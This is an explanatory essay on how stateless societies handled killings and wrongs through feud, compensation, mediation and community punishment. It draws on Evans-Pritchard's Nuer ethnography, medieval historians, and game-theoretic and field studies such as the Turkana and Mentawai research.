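# Feud, arbitration and private enforcement in societies without states

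## What must be done to keep order without a state?

Most people today expect a state to deal with a murder through police, prosecutors, courts and prisons. Many past societies had no such institutions, or only ones with little reach, and the same is true of a few places today. People in these societies still had rules about killing, theft and debt, and ways of making one another keep them. Injured parties and their relatives punished wrongs themselves, respected outsiders helped to end quarrels, and payments to the victim's side served many of the purposes that prisons serve now. Anthropologists have described such arrangements among African herders, historians have studied them in medieval Iceland, and economists have looked for them among medieval merchants who traded beyond the reach of any one ruler's courts.

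*Politics as a Vocation*, by the German sociologist Max Weber, gives the usual definition of a *state* as an organisation that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force over a territory. People other than officials may use force, but only if the state permits it. French law, for example, allows a shopkeeper to hold a thief until the police arrive. Weber added that in the past other bodies, beginning with kin groups, treated the use of force as normal. He reserved the word "anarchy" for a condition in which no institution used violence. A society that runs on feud is not an anarchy in that sense, because many people in it can use force legitimately.

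Statelessness also comes in degrees. Early medieval kings issued laws and appointed local officers, but, as Halsall points out in *Reflections on Early Medieval Violence* (1999), they had no standing army and depended on local magnates to raise troops. Some of the best-recorded cases of private vengeance come from these partly governed kingdoms.

### One killing, five tasks

When someone is killed, somebody has to find out who did it. Where nobody has the job of investigating, the rules can require the killer to make the deed public. The Frankish law code of about 511 set a triple fine for hiding a body or throwing it down a well, and seventh-century Lombard law in Italy punished killings at night more heavily. According to Halsall, the laws treated concealment as worse because it suggested that the killer had no good excuse and because it could send the avengers after the wrong people.

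Somebody must then decide whether the killing was a wrong, since the dead man may have been stealing the cow. The economist David Friedman explains in *Feud Law*, an essay sympathetic to such systems, that if a threat of retaliation works equally well against the guilty and the innocent, it serves extortion as well as justice. The system therefore needs a way to make the threat stronger when the person making it has really been wronged. Among the Romanichal, the main Romany group in Britain, shared norms lead the injured man's friends to back him in a clash and the wrongdoer's friends to stay out of it. In Somaliland, people form a court for each dispute, and its verdict influences the potential allies of both sides.

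The next task is to set the remedy. *Compensation* means goods that the wrongdoer's side pays to the victim's side to end a claim to revenge; for a killing, the older names are blood money and wergild. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard (1940) reports in *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan* that the Nuer, cattle-herders in what is now South Sudan, paid forty to fifty cattle for a death. A customary price spares two angry families from having to bargain over the payment. The price can also be adjusted. Friedman reports that Somali clans sometimes agreed to raise it when they found that the killing between them had gone too far.

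An award is worth little until somebody makes the wrongdoer pay. *Private enforcement* is the general name for detection, prosecution or punishment by the injured party, its allies or its peers. *Self-help* is its bluntest form, in which people act on a grievance with their own force. A Californian farmer whose neighbour keeps letting cattle into his crops, and will not apologise, may drive the animals some way down the road in the wrong direction. Two further devices bring in other people:

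- *Outlawry* withdraws legal protection, so that anyone may harm the outlaw and nobody may help him. In medieval Iceland a man who refused to pay what a court had awarded could end up in this position.
- *Collective liability* makes a whole group answerable for what one member did. The tenth-century English king Edmund legislated against one form of it, when he forbade avengers to strike at a killer's relatives if those relatives had refused to support him.

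Finally, someone has to stop the retaliation. Both families may want peace but fear that the first to give way will look like an easy target. In *mediation*, a third party persuades the two sides to settle but cannot decide for them. Evans-Pritchard's "leopard-skin chief", a ritual specialist among the Nuer, pressed families to accept cattle as compensation but never gave judgment. In *arbitration*, both sides agree in advance to accept a third party's ruling. Icelanders often took their quarrels to a prominent man on these terms. According to Friedman, a man could pay what the arbitrator set without looking weak, but he would make a powerful new enemy if he refused.

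A modern state does all five jobs itself. John Locke, in his *Second Treatise on Government*, treated this combination as the mark of political society. Members give up their private judgment, and the community becomes umpire, with standing rules and men authorised to carry them out. Without a state, the jobs fall to different people, and failure at one can ruin the others. For example, a victim gains nothing from a fair award that nobody collects, and collecting from the wrong man starts a second dispute.

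### Feud, war and revenge

A *feud* is hostility between two groups in which either may retaliate for a killing or injury, usually within shared rules. Families on the border between England and Scotland feuded in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when neither kingdom had effective control there.

Feud differs from war mainly in that there is a recognised way to settle it. Among the Nuer, a killing within a tribe could be settled with cattle, but after a killing between Nuer tribes nobody offered or asked for compensation, and the only response was to fight. Evans-Pritchard therefore defined the tribe as the largest community whose members thought they ought to settle their disputes by arbitration. He admitted that this boundary could shift. Two large sections of a tribe might leave a feud unsettled for so long that people stopped feeling any duty to end it, and the tribe then tended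 to split in two.

The boundary between feud and simple revenge is more contested. Revenge can be a single act, whereas a feud continues. Halsall argues that most early medieval "feuds" were really what he calls customary vengeance. He distinguishes tactical violence, which aims to settle a dispute directly, from strategic violence, which draws attention to a grievance so that others will step in. In a true feud, he argues, every attack is strategic. Each one responds to the last and justifies the next, and a family that accepts compensation is only waiting until it is strong enough to strike. In the early medieval West, he finds, the injured family instead made a great show of anger and of its right to vengeance, which brought in a royal officer or a monastery and usually led to a payment. If no payment followed, the family could lawfully kill by the proper procedure, and the dead man's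 kin had no right to retaliate.

Halsall's main example is a quarrel in Frankish Gaul in the 580s that historians have often treated as a model blood feud. A man named Chramnesind attacked the household of his enemy Sichar in defiance of a tribunal, and forfeited half of the compensation due to him as a result. When he later killed Sichar, he hung the body on a fence post for everyone to see. Halsall reads this as supervised vengeance, since in sixth-century Gaul an injured party could take vengeance only after the local count or judge had ruled for them. A public declaration of enmity served largely to get that official's attention, which Halsall compares to telephoning the police.

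If he is right, much of the Frankish material is evidence about weak states and is of little use for understanding societies that had none. He allows exceptions, including Iceland and an eleventh-century quarrel in Provence between the monks of St-Victor at Marseille and some local knights. The two sides in that quarrel were about equal in power and had no effective authority over them. He used to object to linking scattered killings into a single feud, but now accepts that avengers may have been waiting for a good moment.

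Chris Wickham has a different emphasis in *Early Medieval Italy*. He calls the same kind of conflict feud and argues that it inherently tends towards peace, because the people drawn into it often have ties to both sides and would rather not spend their lives fighting. He argues that long feuds are famous because they are the ones that nobody managed to settle. Fame may also make a feud seem larger than it was, as with the quarrel of the Hatfields and the McCoys in nineteenth-century Appalachia. Friedman counts six killings that came directly from the conflict. After the first four, there were five quiet years until a new governor of Kentucky revived the case.

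The dispute over the word *feud* also has political roots. The word is associated with an old story that barbarian tribes brought private vengeance into Roman lands. *When Was Violence Legitimate* (2026) traces the idea of a specifically Germanic feud to the romantic nationalism that followed Napoleon's conquest of the German states. Halsall adds that the Roman emperor Honorius had already granted rights of vengeance by law in 403 and 413, about a century before the earliest "barbarian" codes. Some of the disagreement is only about labels. Friedman opens his essay on feud law with a long passage from Halsall, but stops just before Halsall denies that what he has described is feud. The two agree on the mechanism but leave open how much it depended on having a king's officer nearby.

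### Hobbes and the reply to him

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic reason to doubt that people can live together without a state in *Leviathan* (1651). He starts from the claim that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Everyone therefore has some hope of getting what he wants, and two people who want the same thing become enemies. Since each knows this about the other, the safest course is to strike first. People also fight for reputation, even over a word or a smile. Hobbes concludes that without a common power to keep them in awe, people live in a war "of every man against every man", with no farming worth the effort, no trade by sea, and no law or justice. Promises do not help, he argues later in the book, because "covenants without the sword are but words".

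Hobbes wrote that he did not think the whole world had ever lived in a state of war at once, though he believed that many peoples in America did in his own day, with no government beyond that of small families. By war he meant a known readiness to fight rather than constant fighting, just as bad weather means a stretch of days inclined to rain rather than a single shower.

The standard reply is that people without a ruler can still have rules. Evans-Pritchard wrote of the Nuer, who had no government, that "within a tribe there is law": they had machinery for settling disputes and felt a duty to settle them sooner or later. In his book *The Nuer*, published the same year, he wrote that they lacked law in the sense of rulings by an impartial authority with power to enforce them. *The Politics and Philosophical Genealogy of Evans-Pritchard's The Nuer* (Free, 1991) quotes that passage, which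 also contains the phrase "ordered anarchy". The two statements are consistent because they use different definitions of law. Hobbes ties law to a common power, so the Nuer had none by his definition.

So the reply defeats the claim that people without a ruler have no notion of right and wrong, but it does less against the claim about war. Evans-Pritchard describes feuding communities as living in latent hostility, in which a dead man's relatives take revenge when they get the chance. That is close to what Hobbes meant by war, which was a known readiness to fight rather than constant fighting. Hobbes's argument is probably weaker where he reasons about individuals and treats allies mostly as a danger. He concedes that kings, who also have no common power over them, stay permanently armed against each other without reducing their subjects to misery. If kin groups can shelter their members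 in a similar way, their members need not live in misery either, at least inside the group, and relatives provide the force that Hobbes thought agreements needed.

### Three different claims

Arguments about stateless order often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The first claim, that such order existed, is the easiest to support. Evans-Pritchard estimated that there were about 300,000 Nuer, with between 30,000 and 45,000 in each of the largest tribes, and he described rules for dealing with homicide that worked without a government.

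The second claim is that this order was tolerable to live under. Judging that requires knowing how many people died, how the weak fared against the strong, and what happened to outsiders. Nuer tribes at war with each other did not spear or enslave women and children, but their raids on the neighbouring Dinka were persistent and often brutal. Within the community, the hard case is an old man without allies, and Friedman lists protecting the weak among the problems that any feud system has to solve. A fair judgment would also compare these societies with the states their members could actually have had, which were usually harsh.

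The third claim, that private enforcement could keep order by itself at modern scale, has the least evidence. Friedman grants that no modern state settles conflicts among its citizens by feud. Groups inside modern states do, and neighbours everywhere punish one another in small ways, but with police in the background. Among the Nuer, settlement was quick within a village and became harder as the groups grew, which is at least a reason to doubt that private enforcement would work at modern scale. Friedman says that real societies have solved every problem a feud system faces, but his argument relies heavily on medieval Iceland, which he can cite for each problem, and on the texts that describe it.

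### The sources and their biases

None of the evidence comes from a neutral observer. Anthropologists did much of the classic fieldwork under colonial rule. The government of the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan paid for most of Evans-Pritchard's research, and British forces had broken Nuer resistance by 1930, so some of what he wrote about feud describes a practice that the new administration was already changing. Critics have read his work as a product of colonial domination, but Free objects that he was no apologist for empire and points to his sympathetic book on an anti-colonial movement in Cyrenaica. The Icelandic sagas are prose narratives written down generations after most of the events in them, and quarrels that were settled quietly were less likely to make a good story. Law books record what lawmakers wanted. Charlemagne tried to ban all vengeance in 802, and Halsall doubts that practice always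 followed. He also warns that early medieval records are isolated snapshots, in which a long feud would be hard to see. *Was there really such a thing as feud in the High Middle Ages* (2011) adds that the surviving texts are often removed from the acts they describe, which makes it hard for historians to recover the phrases by which people at the time recognised a feud. Merchants' letters come mostly from traders who stayed in business and had reason to sound trustworthy, and court records leave out the bargains that people kept and the frauds that nobody pursued.

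## Why would anyone punish when nobody is in command?

In a society without police, a wrongdoer has something to fear only if other people are willing to punish him. Punishing takes effort and can be dangerous, so it is not obvious why anyone would do it. A second puzzle is how large the expected penalty must be to deter cheating.

### When honesty pays

Suppose two people trade every month, and in any month one could cheat the other. Let g be the one-time gain from cheating, and v what a trader earns each period by staying in good standing. People give future earnings less weight than present ones, partly from impatience and partly because the relationship may end for some other reason. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the next period. The period after that gets a weight of δ², and so on, so the future of the relationship is worth

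v(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = v·δ/(1 − δ).

A cheat loses all of this if the others find out and never deal with him again. If p is the chance that they find out, cheating does not pay as long as

g ≤ p·v·δ/(1 − δ).

This is the *honesty condition*. With δ = 0.9 and v = 10, the future at risk is worth 90 if discovery is certain and 45 if the chance of discovery is 50%. A trader who could gain 60 by cheating would therefore stay honest if discovery were certain, but cheat if the chance were 50%. The result is very sensitive to δ. A trader who gives the next period half the weight of this one (δ = 0.5) has only 10 at risk, even if discovery is certain.

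The formula assumes that exclusion is permanent. If the others take the cheat back after one period, he risks at most 9. It also assumes that he has nowhere else to go. If he can move to the next valley, v should count only what he could not earn there. The same logic applies to beatings and fines, with the harm from the beating or the amount of the fine replacing the lost trade.

Between two people, p is usually high because the victim knows what happened, but v covers only one relationship. Bringing in more people raises v. For example, suppose a trader has ten partners, each worth 1 per period to him, and he cheats one of them. He loses 9 if only the victim drops him and 90 if all ten do. Even if the other nine hear of it only half the time, he can expect to lose about 50. Economists call this *community enforcement*, and the difficulty is that the other partners have to learn what happened.

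Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that people don't need a stranger's whole history if he carries a label, such as "in good standing", that is updated honestly after each encounter. The label has to distinguish a man who cheated from a man who refused to deal with a cheat, or else anyone who punishes will look like a wrongdoer himself.

Kandori also studied the case in which people know only what has happened to them. Cooperation can still survive if everyone who has been cheated starts cheating everyone he meets. The cheating then spreads until it reaches the person who started it, but most of those who suffer along the way are innocent. The threat is also hard to believe, because a person who has just been cheated might prefer to accept the loss quietly and preserve trust a little longer. And a single mistake could end cooperation throughout the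 community. Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) showed that cooperation can survive a small rate of error if everyone sees a shared random signal that tells them when to stop punishing and start afresh.

Collective liability probably falls between the two cases. A man who cannot tell which member of a family robbed him can often still tell which family it was.

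### Who bears the cost of punishing

All of this assumes that the others will carry out the punishment. You lose nothing by refusing to deal with a cheat who would have cheated you too. But if he robs strangers and treats you well, you lose a good customer by boycotting him, and beating him or seizing his cattle is even riskier.

In a village of a hundred people, someone who punishes a thief might lose 5 units but deter later thefts that would have taken 1 unit from every villager. The village as a whole would gain 95, but the punisher would lose 4 overall, so everyone waits for somebody else to act, a problem called *second-order free riding*. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* describes the evolutionary version, in which people who leave the punishing to others do better than the punishers, and the population gradually becomes less cooperative.

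One proposed solution is to punish people who fail to punish. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, credit Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson with showing in 1992 that natural selection can favour this strategy, and a well-known model of medieval merchants by Milgrom, North and Weingast relies on the same device. However, people who punish only to avoid punishment will enforce a harmful rule as readily as a useful one. Boyd and Richerson acknowledge this in their title, which describes punishment as allowing the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)". Another problem is that when experimenters allow this extra round of punishment, many subjects use it against the enforcers, as Sarah Mathew (2017) notes in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*.

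People might punish because it improves their reputation. Mathew cites some work in which punishers gain standing, but also a study in which people liked them less than those who stood aside. Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman (2021), in *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, ran 24 studies with 21,296 participants and found that people see those who compensate a victim as better partners than those who punish the offender. Even observers who favoured punishment preferred the compensators. This suggests that someone who wants a good reputation would do better to help replace a stolen cow than to beat the thief.

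The third solution is to leave punishment to the victim's allies, who benefit from it. They may share in the compensation, and they show that attacks on their side will be punished. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* argues that even people who punish on a stranger's behalf are really protecting themselves. If so, the village example understates the punisher's share of the benefit.

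Relying on allies to punish leaves victims without allies unprotected, and the wrongdoer may see the allies' punishment as just another attack. In *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, Muñoz Herrera and Nikiforakis varied whether the punisher was the victim or an unaffected outsider, to test whether people retaliate when they suspect the punisher of wanting revenge. They concluded that this suspicion drives retaliation. That is a problem for any system that relies on relatives, because the people with the best reason to punish are also the most likely to start a feud.

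It may also be possible to make punishment cheaper:

- *Acting together.* In a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, which Hadfield and Weingast summarise, the cost to each punisher falls as more people join in. Punishers first signal that they are willing, and they hold back if too few others do the same. In the stable outcome, a group tends to have just enough punishers to make the effort worthwhile.
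- *Leaving it to the strong.* Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, found that laboratory groups tacitly left the job to their strongest member, even when that person lost money by doing it. Specialised enforcers, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky have modelled, take this further.
- *Needing less of it.* Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, argue that a modest amount of punishment can bring in a lot of cooperation.

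Some people may punish simply because they care about justice. *Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* points out that young children will give up something of their own to punish someone who has wronged another child, often with no reputation to gain. That would soften the free-rider problem, but how much is hard to say, because laboratory games probably exaggerate how willing people are to punish. *Do humans really punish altruistically* lists five faults in the standard game. One is that the third party can take no action except to punish, so any mistake counts as punishment.

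For feuding societies, I would worry more about a different feature of these experiments.

Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, observe that in most studies where the option to punish raises cooperation overall, the person punished cannot retaliate. They also cite a comparison of 18 societies in which punishment did more good in rich, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones, though there were signs that journals had favoured positive results.

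### Agreeing on what counts as a wrong

People who are willing to punish achieve little if they all punish different things. Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Weingast, a political scientist, built their model of law without central enforcement around this problem.

A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, who pay in advance. To put numbers on it, let the price be 10, the cost of delivering properly 6, and δ 0.9. The seller saves 6 by cheating one buyer. If that buyer then boycotts him for one period, he loses a profit of 4, which is worth 3.6 to him now. That is too little to deter him, but a boycott by both buyers costs him 7.2, which is enough. In general, with price P and cost c, it takes both buyers to deter the seller when

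δP/(1 + δ) < c < 2δP/(1 + 2δ).

The buyers cannot meet to plan a boycott, and they have different ideas of what the seller owes them. One may treat a week's delay as a breach of contract while the other hardly notices. Neither can predict the other's judgment, because it depends on the details of the other's business. A third party, such as village elders or a merchants' guild, can judge whether a delivery was wrongful but has no power to punish anyone.

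After a bad delivery, the first buyer boycotts the seller for two periods and announces whose rules it is following. The second buyer then decides whether to join for the second period. Joining means giving up one period of trade, but the seller will from then on expect both buyers to boycott any breach of those rules, including one against the second buyer. Suppose the goods are worth 15 to the second buyer and the rules match its view of its contracts exactly. Joining is then worthwhile if the seller would otherwise get a chance to cheat it in more than about 3 per cent of periods. The first buyer gives up more trade and risks acting alone, so it needs rules that fit its interests more closely.

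The same reasoning keeps the boycotts going later. If one buyer stays out, the other concludes that the rules no longer suit the first buyer and stops boycotting too, and the seller goes back to cheating. So a buyer who skips a boycott to save one good trade loses its own protection. Hadfield and Weingast avoid the usual device of punishing those who fail to punish, because they find it hard to justify from outside the model.

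They derive several familiar features of law from what the buyers need:

- *Generality.* The rules must cover wrongs against both buyers, since neither will give up trade to enforce rules that protect only the other.
- *Openness.* Nobody knows in advance what the other buyer will come to care about, so each needs a way to bring its own circumstances before whoever interprets the rules.
- *Stability.* The seller only needs to know the rules for the current period. The buyers give up trade now for protection later, so they need the rules to last.
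- *Clarity.* If the two buyers could honestly disagree about whether a delivery was wrongful, neither would know what to make of the other's absence from a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast think this is why legal systems tend to have one final interpreter.

General rules, in this sense, can still be unfair, because they have to serve only the people whose help is needed to punish. In Hadfield and Weingast's example of two elite buyers and a peasant, if the elite buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the rules can ignore wrongs against the peasant. The model therefore gives no reason to expect a society without a state to protect people whose help in punishing it does not need.

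The model also assumes that everyone sees every delivery, which amounts to setting p at 1, and can look up the rules for free. Buyers never make false complaints, so the extortion that worried Friedman cannot arise, and the seller never retaliates. Every boycott needs both buyers, so nobody can free-ride. The model does not explain where the third party comes from. It also has another possible outcome, in which nobody ever boycotts because a lone boycott achieves nothing.

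Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge most of this. They conjecture that free riding would do less damage in their setting than in other models, because anyone who stays out makes the others doubt the system. But they also suggest that free riding in larger communities may be a key reason states took over enforcement. *What is Law?*, Truth on the Market's summary of the paper, describes the paper's aim as an existence proof rather than a prediction. That seems right, since the model shows that self-interested people could keep order this way, and fieldwork is needed to show whether anyone does.

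### Deserters among the Turkana

The Turkana are herders in northern Kenya who raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Mathew and Boyd (2011) chose them because raiding ought to attract many free riders, as they explain in *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*. A raiding party has several hundred men, most of whom are neither relatives nor everyday companions. According to Mathew's later paper, each man runs about a 1 per cent risk of being killed, and the benefits go partly to people who took no risk.

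The study covered 88 recent raids. *Supporting Information*, published with the paper, describes nine and a half months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010. Mathew recruited nomadic herders when they visited a town near the ethnic border, because raids made their own settlements too dangerous to work in. A press account, *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), reports that the researchers interviewed 118 men. In 43 per cent of raids at least one man had deserted before the fighting, and in 45 per cent somebody had behaved badly enough during the raid to deserve punishment. The community usually punished an offender by tying him to a tree and beating him, and could also fine him.

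This is good evidence that people outside a man's family will punish him for letting the group down, but weaker evidence that punishment keeps the others fighting. The percentages show how often there was cause for punishment, not how often punishment followed, and there is no comparison with similar raids by men who faced no sanctions. Warriors also fight for cattle and prestige. A man who ran away put his companions in danger, so those who beat him may have had a grievance of their own.

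To study second-order free riding, Mathew (2017) told Turkana adults stories about a warrior who sees a comrade act as a coward, and varied how the warrior responded. Seventy people compared a warrior who punished the coward with one who did nothing, and disapproved far more of the latter. Another sixty judged warriors who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man, and disapproved of them even more strongly. Listeners also tended to think it wrong to punish alone without consulting others, or for someone outside the proper group to punish. For cowardice, that group is the offender's age mates, men born within about four to seven years of one another who herd and raid together.

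These attitudes seem close to what the theory requires. People agree on what counts as a wrong and who should respond to it, and think badly of those who shirk. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* uses the Turkana in discussing a middle ground between informal sanctions and a full public enforcement body. But Mathew heard of no actual case in which anyone had directly punished a man for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare or hard to spot, or milder consequences enough. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence so far is about what people say they would do.

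### Thieves among the Mentawai

Singh and Garfield (2022) looked for the same thing among the Mentawai of Siberut, an island off Sumatra, and did not find it. The Mentawai live in patrilineal clans, grow sago, keep pigs and hunt. Someone who steals a pig or commits adultery is expected to pay the victim compensation, called *tulou*. By custom, a thief owes twice the value of what he took, half as replacement and half as penalty.

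Singh carried out 199 interviews with 95 people in 2017 and collected 444 cases, of which 302 were reliable enough to use. In the 249 cases where the wrongdoer paid, only the victim, the victim's spouse or close relatives had demanded payment. In four cases the wrongdoer refused to pay and lost property, which only the victim or the victim's immediate family took. The researchers found no case of people shunning a wrongdoer who failed to pay or a victim who let the matter drop.

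No payment followed in 51 of 298 cases, or 17 per cent. The odds of payment within a clan were a little over half those between clans. Singh and Garfield take this difference as a sign that payment serves to repair relationships, since relatives have other ties to hold them together. They acknowledge that relatives may instead be less willing to make each other pay.

The honesty condition shows that the custom is mild. A thief who has to pay back double breaks even if he is caught half the time. If one known theft in six goes uncompensated, as in the sample overall, he breaks even when caught about 60 per cent of the time. The Mentawai do demand more when the wrongdoer hid what he had done, which makes sense if hidden wrongs are less likely to be discovered.

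Outsiders mediated in 108 of the 217 cases with the relevant information. The mediator was usually an elder, a shaman or a local official. In one case, a man's deer trap killed the only cow in the area. About thirty people gathered to discuss it, and two local officials mediated. The cow's owner asked for two cows, a chainsaw, pigs, cooking woks and more. At one point the families shouted at each other about old accusations of sorcery. After two and a half hours, the owner's side had dropped its demands for the chainsaw and one of the cows, and his eldest son explained that he wanted good relations in the years ahead. The officials made suggestions but seem to have had no power to enforce them.

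The study relied on interviews about past cases, which make gossip and lost reputation hard to detect. The researchers also left out cases that ended in something other than payment or non-payment, such as a counter-attack, so the sample leans towards peaceful outcomes. One participant described a coordinated execution elsewhere in southern Siberut, but the data include no such case. People may also keep their demands moderate so that Indonesian officials stay away.

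### Why the two studies differ

Singh and Garfield attribute the studies' different findings to the kinds of wrong they looked at. A deserter harms everyone who depends on the raid, whereas a pig thief harms one household. They suggest that the Mentawai might also punish as a community if they fought large wars together. They cite similar findings by Polly Wiessner among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, where outsiders helped with compensation and with restoring relations but did little punishing.

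The Turkana evidence partly supports this explanation. When a Turkana man commits adultery, the husband's clan may beat him and seize his animals. The clan members are the victim's allies, and Singh and Garfield similarly count close relatives among the Mentawai as aggrieved parties rather than outsiders. Mathew's listeners disapproved of a husband who let adultery pass almost as they did of a warrior who ignored cowardice, which she found odd for a dispute between two men. She suggests the reason is that clan members help pay for a man's marriage and so have a stake in it.

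## How did lineage societies deal with a killing?

Much of the argument about feud goes back to one ethnography, Evans-Pritchard's *The Nuer* (1940). No Nuer chief could order a man to pay for a killing, so the response came from relatives, and depended above all on how closely the killer was related to the dead man. Evans-Pritchard's population figures are rough (about 200,000 in the book and 300,000 in his shorter essay of the same year), but he is much more exact about who owed what to whom.

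### Who takes whose side

The Nuer trace descent through men. A *segmentary lineage* is a descent group with nested branches that oppose one another but unite against more distant kin. In the family tree below, A and B are brothers, C is their first cousin, and D is their second cousin.

```
Founder
├── Elder son
│   ├── First grandson ───── A and B
│   └── Second grandson ──── C
└── Younger son
    ├── Third grandson ───── D
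    └── Fourth grandson ──── E
```

If A kills C, the dispute sets the first grandson's descendants against the second grandson's, and D and E can stay out of it. If A kills D, the whole elder branch unites against the whole younger branch, so C sides with A even though the two might have been fighting the year before. If A kills an outsider, everyone in the tree sides with him. If A kills B, the situation is awkward because the men who ought to avenge B are the same men who ought to protect A.

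Nuer described whole districts to Evans-Pritchard in this way. The Lou tribe had two main sections, Gun and Mor. Gun contained Rumjok and Gaatbal, and Gaatbal contained Leng and Nyarkwac. Leng and Nyarkwac had a long feud with each other, but if Nyarkwac quarrelled with Rumjok, as it had recently done over water, Leng would join Nyarkwac. If Gun fought Mor, Rumjok and Gaatbal would fight together. These sections were groups of villages whose inhabitants came from many lineages. Each had a core lineage from the tribe's dominant clan, and people spoke as if everyone living there belonged to it.

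The duty to take revenge was much narrower than the duty to join a fight. Avengers could kill the killer or his close relatives in the male line, but not the sons of his mother's brother or of his aunts. After Nyarkwac fought Leng, a few small lineages were at feud because one had killed a member of another. Related lineages that had fought elsewhere on the same day had no part in those feuds.

Other customs limited the damage. Men from the same village fought with clubs, because a spear might kill someone and split the community. Nobody else could join in. In fights between villages, men used spears and every adult man took part. Evans-Pritchard thought such a fight could not be stopped before many people had died, and that this made people reluctant to start one unless they were very angry.

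### From the killing to the cattle

A Nuer man who killed someone from another village hurried to the home of a leopard-skin chief, who had a sacred tie to the earth. The Nuer believed that the dead man's blood had entered the killer's body, so he could not eat or drink until the chief had let it out by cutting his arm with a fishing spear. The killer supplied a steer, ram or he-goat, and the chief sacrificed it. Nobody could shed blood in a chief's homestead, so the killer stayed there as his guest. The dead man's relatives watched from time to time and would spear him if he came out, though Evans-Pritchard says they were not very persistent.

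The chief might wait some weeks, until the family had held the mortuary ceremony and tempers had cooled. He first found out how many cattle the killer's people had and whether they would pay. Then he asked the dead man's family to accept cattle. They refused, because honour required it, and he kept pressing. More distant relatives, who would get none of the cattle and so had less pride to defend, urged the family to agree. When the close relatives gave way, they announced that they did so only to honour the chief.

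If a dead man's family refused compensation too long, the Nuer leopard-skin chief could threaten a curse. He would rub ashes on an ox's back and declare that many of the family would die if they insisted on revenge. As he raised his spear to kill the ox, one of them would seize his arm and say that they would take the cattle. Evans-Pritchard concluded that families encouraged the threat because it allowed them to settle without shame.

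The forty to fifty cattle owed for a death rarely arrived all at once. Once about twenty had arrived, the two sides held the ceremonies of atonement, and the killer's relatives could go about without much fear of an ambush. The rest could take years, and the dead man's relatives often seized the last animals from the pastures. The chief delivered the cattle because the killer's people would not have dared to bring them. The dead man's relatives shared out some of the cattle and used the others to marry a wife in his name, so that he would have heirs.

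If each side had lost a man, both still paid, though perhaps only twenty cattle each. The payment for killing a closer relative, such as a cousin, was also about twenty. The killer's uncles, who would normally have helped him pay, were then among those entitled to receive the cattle. Some cattle still had to change hands, because the dead man needed a wife and his ghost needed sacrifices.

Until the payment and sacrifices were complete, the two families could not eat or drink together or use the same dishes, even in somebody else's home. They believed that anyone who did so would die. Close relatives might keep apart for a generation or two afterwards. The chief told everyone that the feud was over, but at the wedding held for the dead man, his kin prayed for a son who would avenge him and assured his ghost that they would one day take revenge with the spear.

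This is close to what Halsall calls a true feud, in which a family that accepts compensation is only waiting for a chance to take revenge. Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that a feud never ends. But settlements between villages with many ties usually held, regardless of what people had promised the ghost.

Evans-Pritchard attended only one discussion between a chief and a dead man's relatives, and he says the circumstances were unusual. Most of his account therefore describes how Nuer said a settlement ought to go. He does not report how many killings ended in full payment.

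### Why the mediator could not give orders

Among the leopard-skin chiefs whose clans Evans-Pritchard knew, most belonged to clans that were not dominant in any tribe. They were outsiders to the rivalries between the main lineages, which he thought made them better mediators, but they also had no powerful kin to enforce their decisions. Nuer treated them like anyone else in daily life. People told him, "We took hold of them and gave them leopard skins," so that they would do the talking at sacrifices for homicide.

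A chief often gained nothing from settling a killing. He received two animals but had to give one to a relative who helped him. He was also expected to contribute a cow to the killer's payment, and he had fed the killer for weeks.

The chief was useful because he gave each side something it could not easily get for itself. The killer got a safe place to stay, and the dead man's family got a reason to give way without seeming afraid. Neither mattered much to a family that still wanted revenge, and Evans-Pritchard thought a chief could succeed only when both sides already wanted to settle.

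In other disputes, the chief and the elders of both sides might talk until everyone agreed. Evans-Pritchard heard about this procedure but never saw it. He lived among the Nuer for a year and never heard a case brought before any person or tribunal. People could recite a list of payments, such as ten cattle for a broken leg or a lost eye, but he recorded nobody who had received such a payment except from a government court. An adulterer owed five cows and an ox, but husbands seldom managed to collect them.

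He concluded that people paid mainly because they feared that the injured man and his relatives would turn to violence. Relatives would back a man only if he had a good claim, but a man with a good claim and a weak lineage would probably get nothing. The Nuer reduced the problem of second-order free riding by making revenge a duty of close kin, who were disgraced if they made no effort. This duty gave little help to someone with few kin.

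### Why distance made settlement harder

Within a village, a killer's side often handed over a cow immediately to keep the peace. If a man wounded someone from a nearby village, his neighbours might send the victim's people the spear to treat with magic and a sheep to sacrifice. This made the family more likely to accept compensation if the victim died. Between larger sections, unsettled deaths accumulated, especially when a battle had killed several people. People said that compensation was due between the largest sections of a tribe, but Evans-Pritchard doubted that Gun and Mor would actually pay each other. Two sections of the Gaajok tribe had killed so many of each other's men that all payments had lapsed.

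The farther apart two families lived, the less they wanted to settle a killing and the less pressure they faced to do so. Neighbours shared pastures and meals and had relatives in common, so an open feud made ordinary life very difficult. A killer's family paid because it feared an attack, and people who lived far away were much less likely to attack.

Living close together also gave neighbours more to quarrel about. In one part of western Nuer country, villages within a five-mile radius were often at feud. Evans-Pritchard concluded that people felt greater hostility between villages than between tribes. On his account, a feud could last only if the two sides lived close enough to keep up hostilities but far enough apart to manage without each other.

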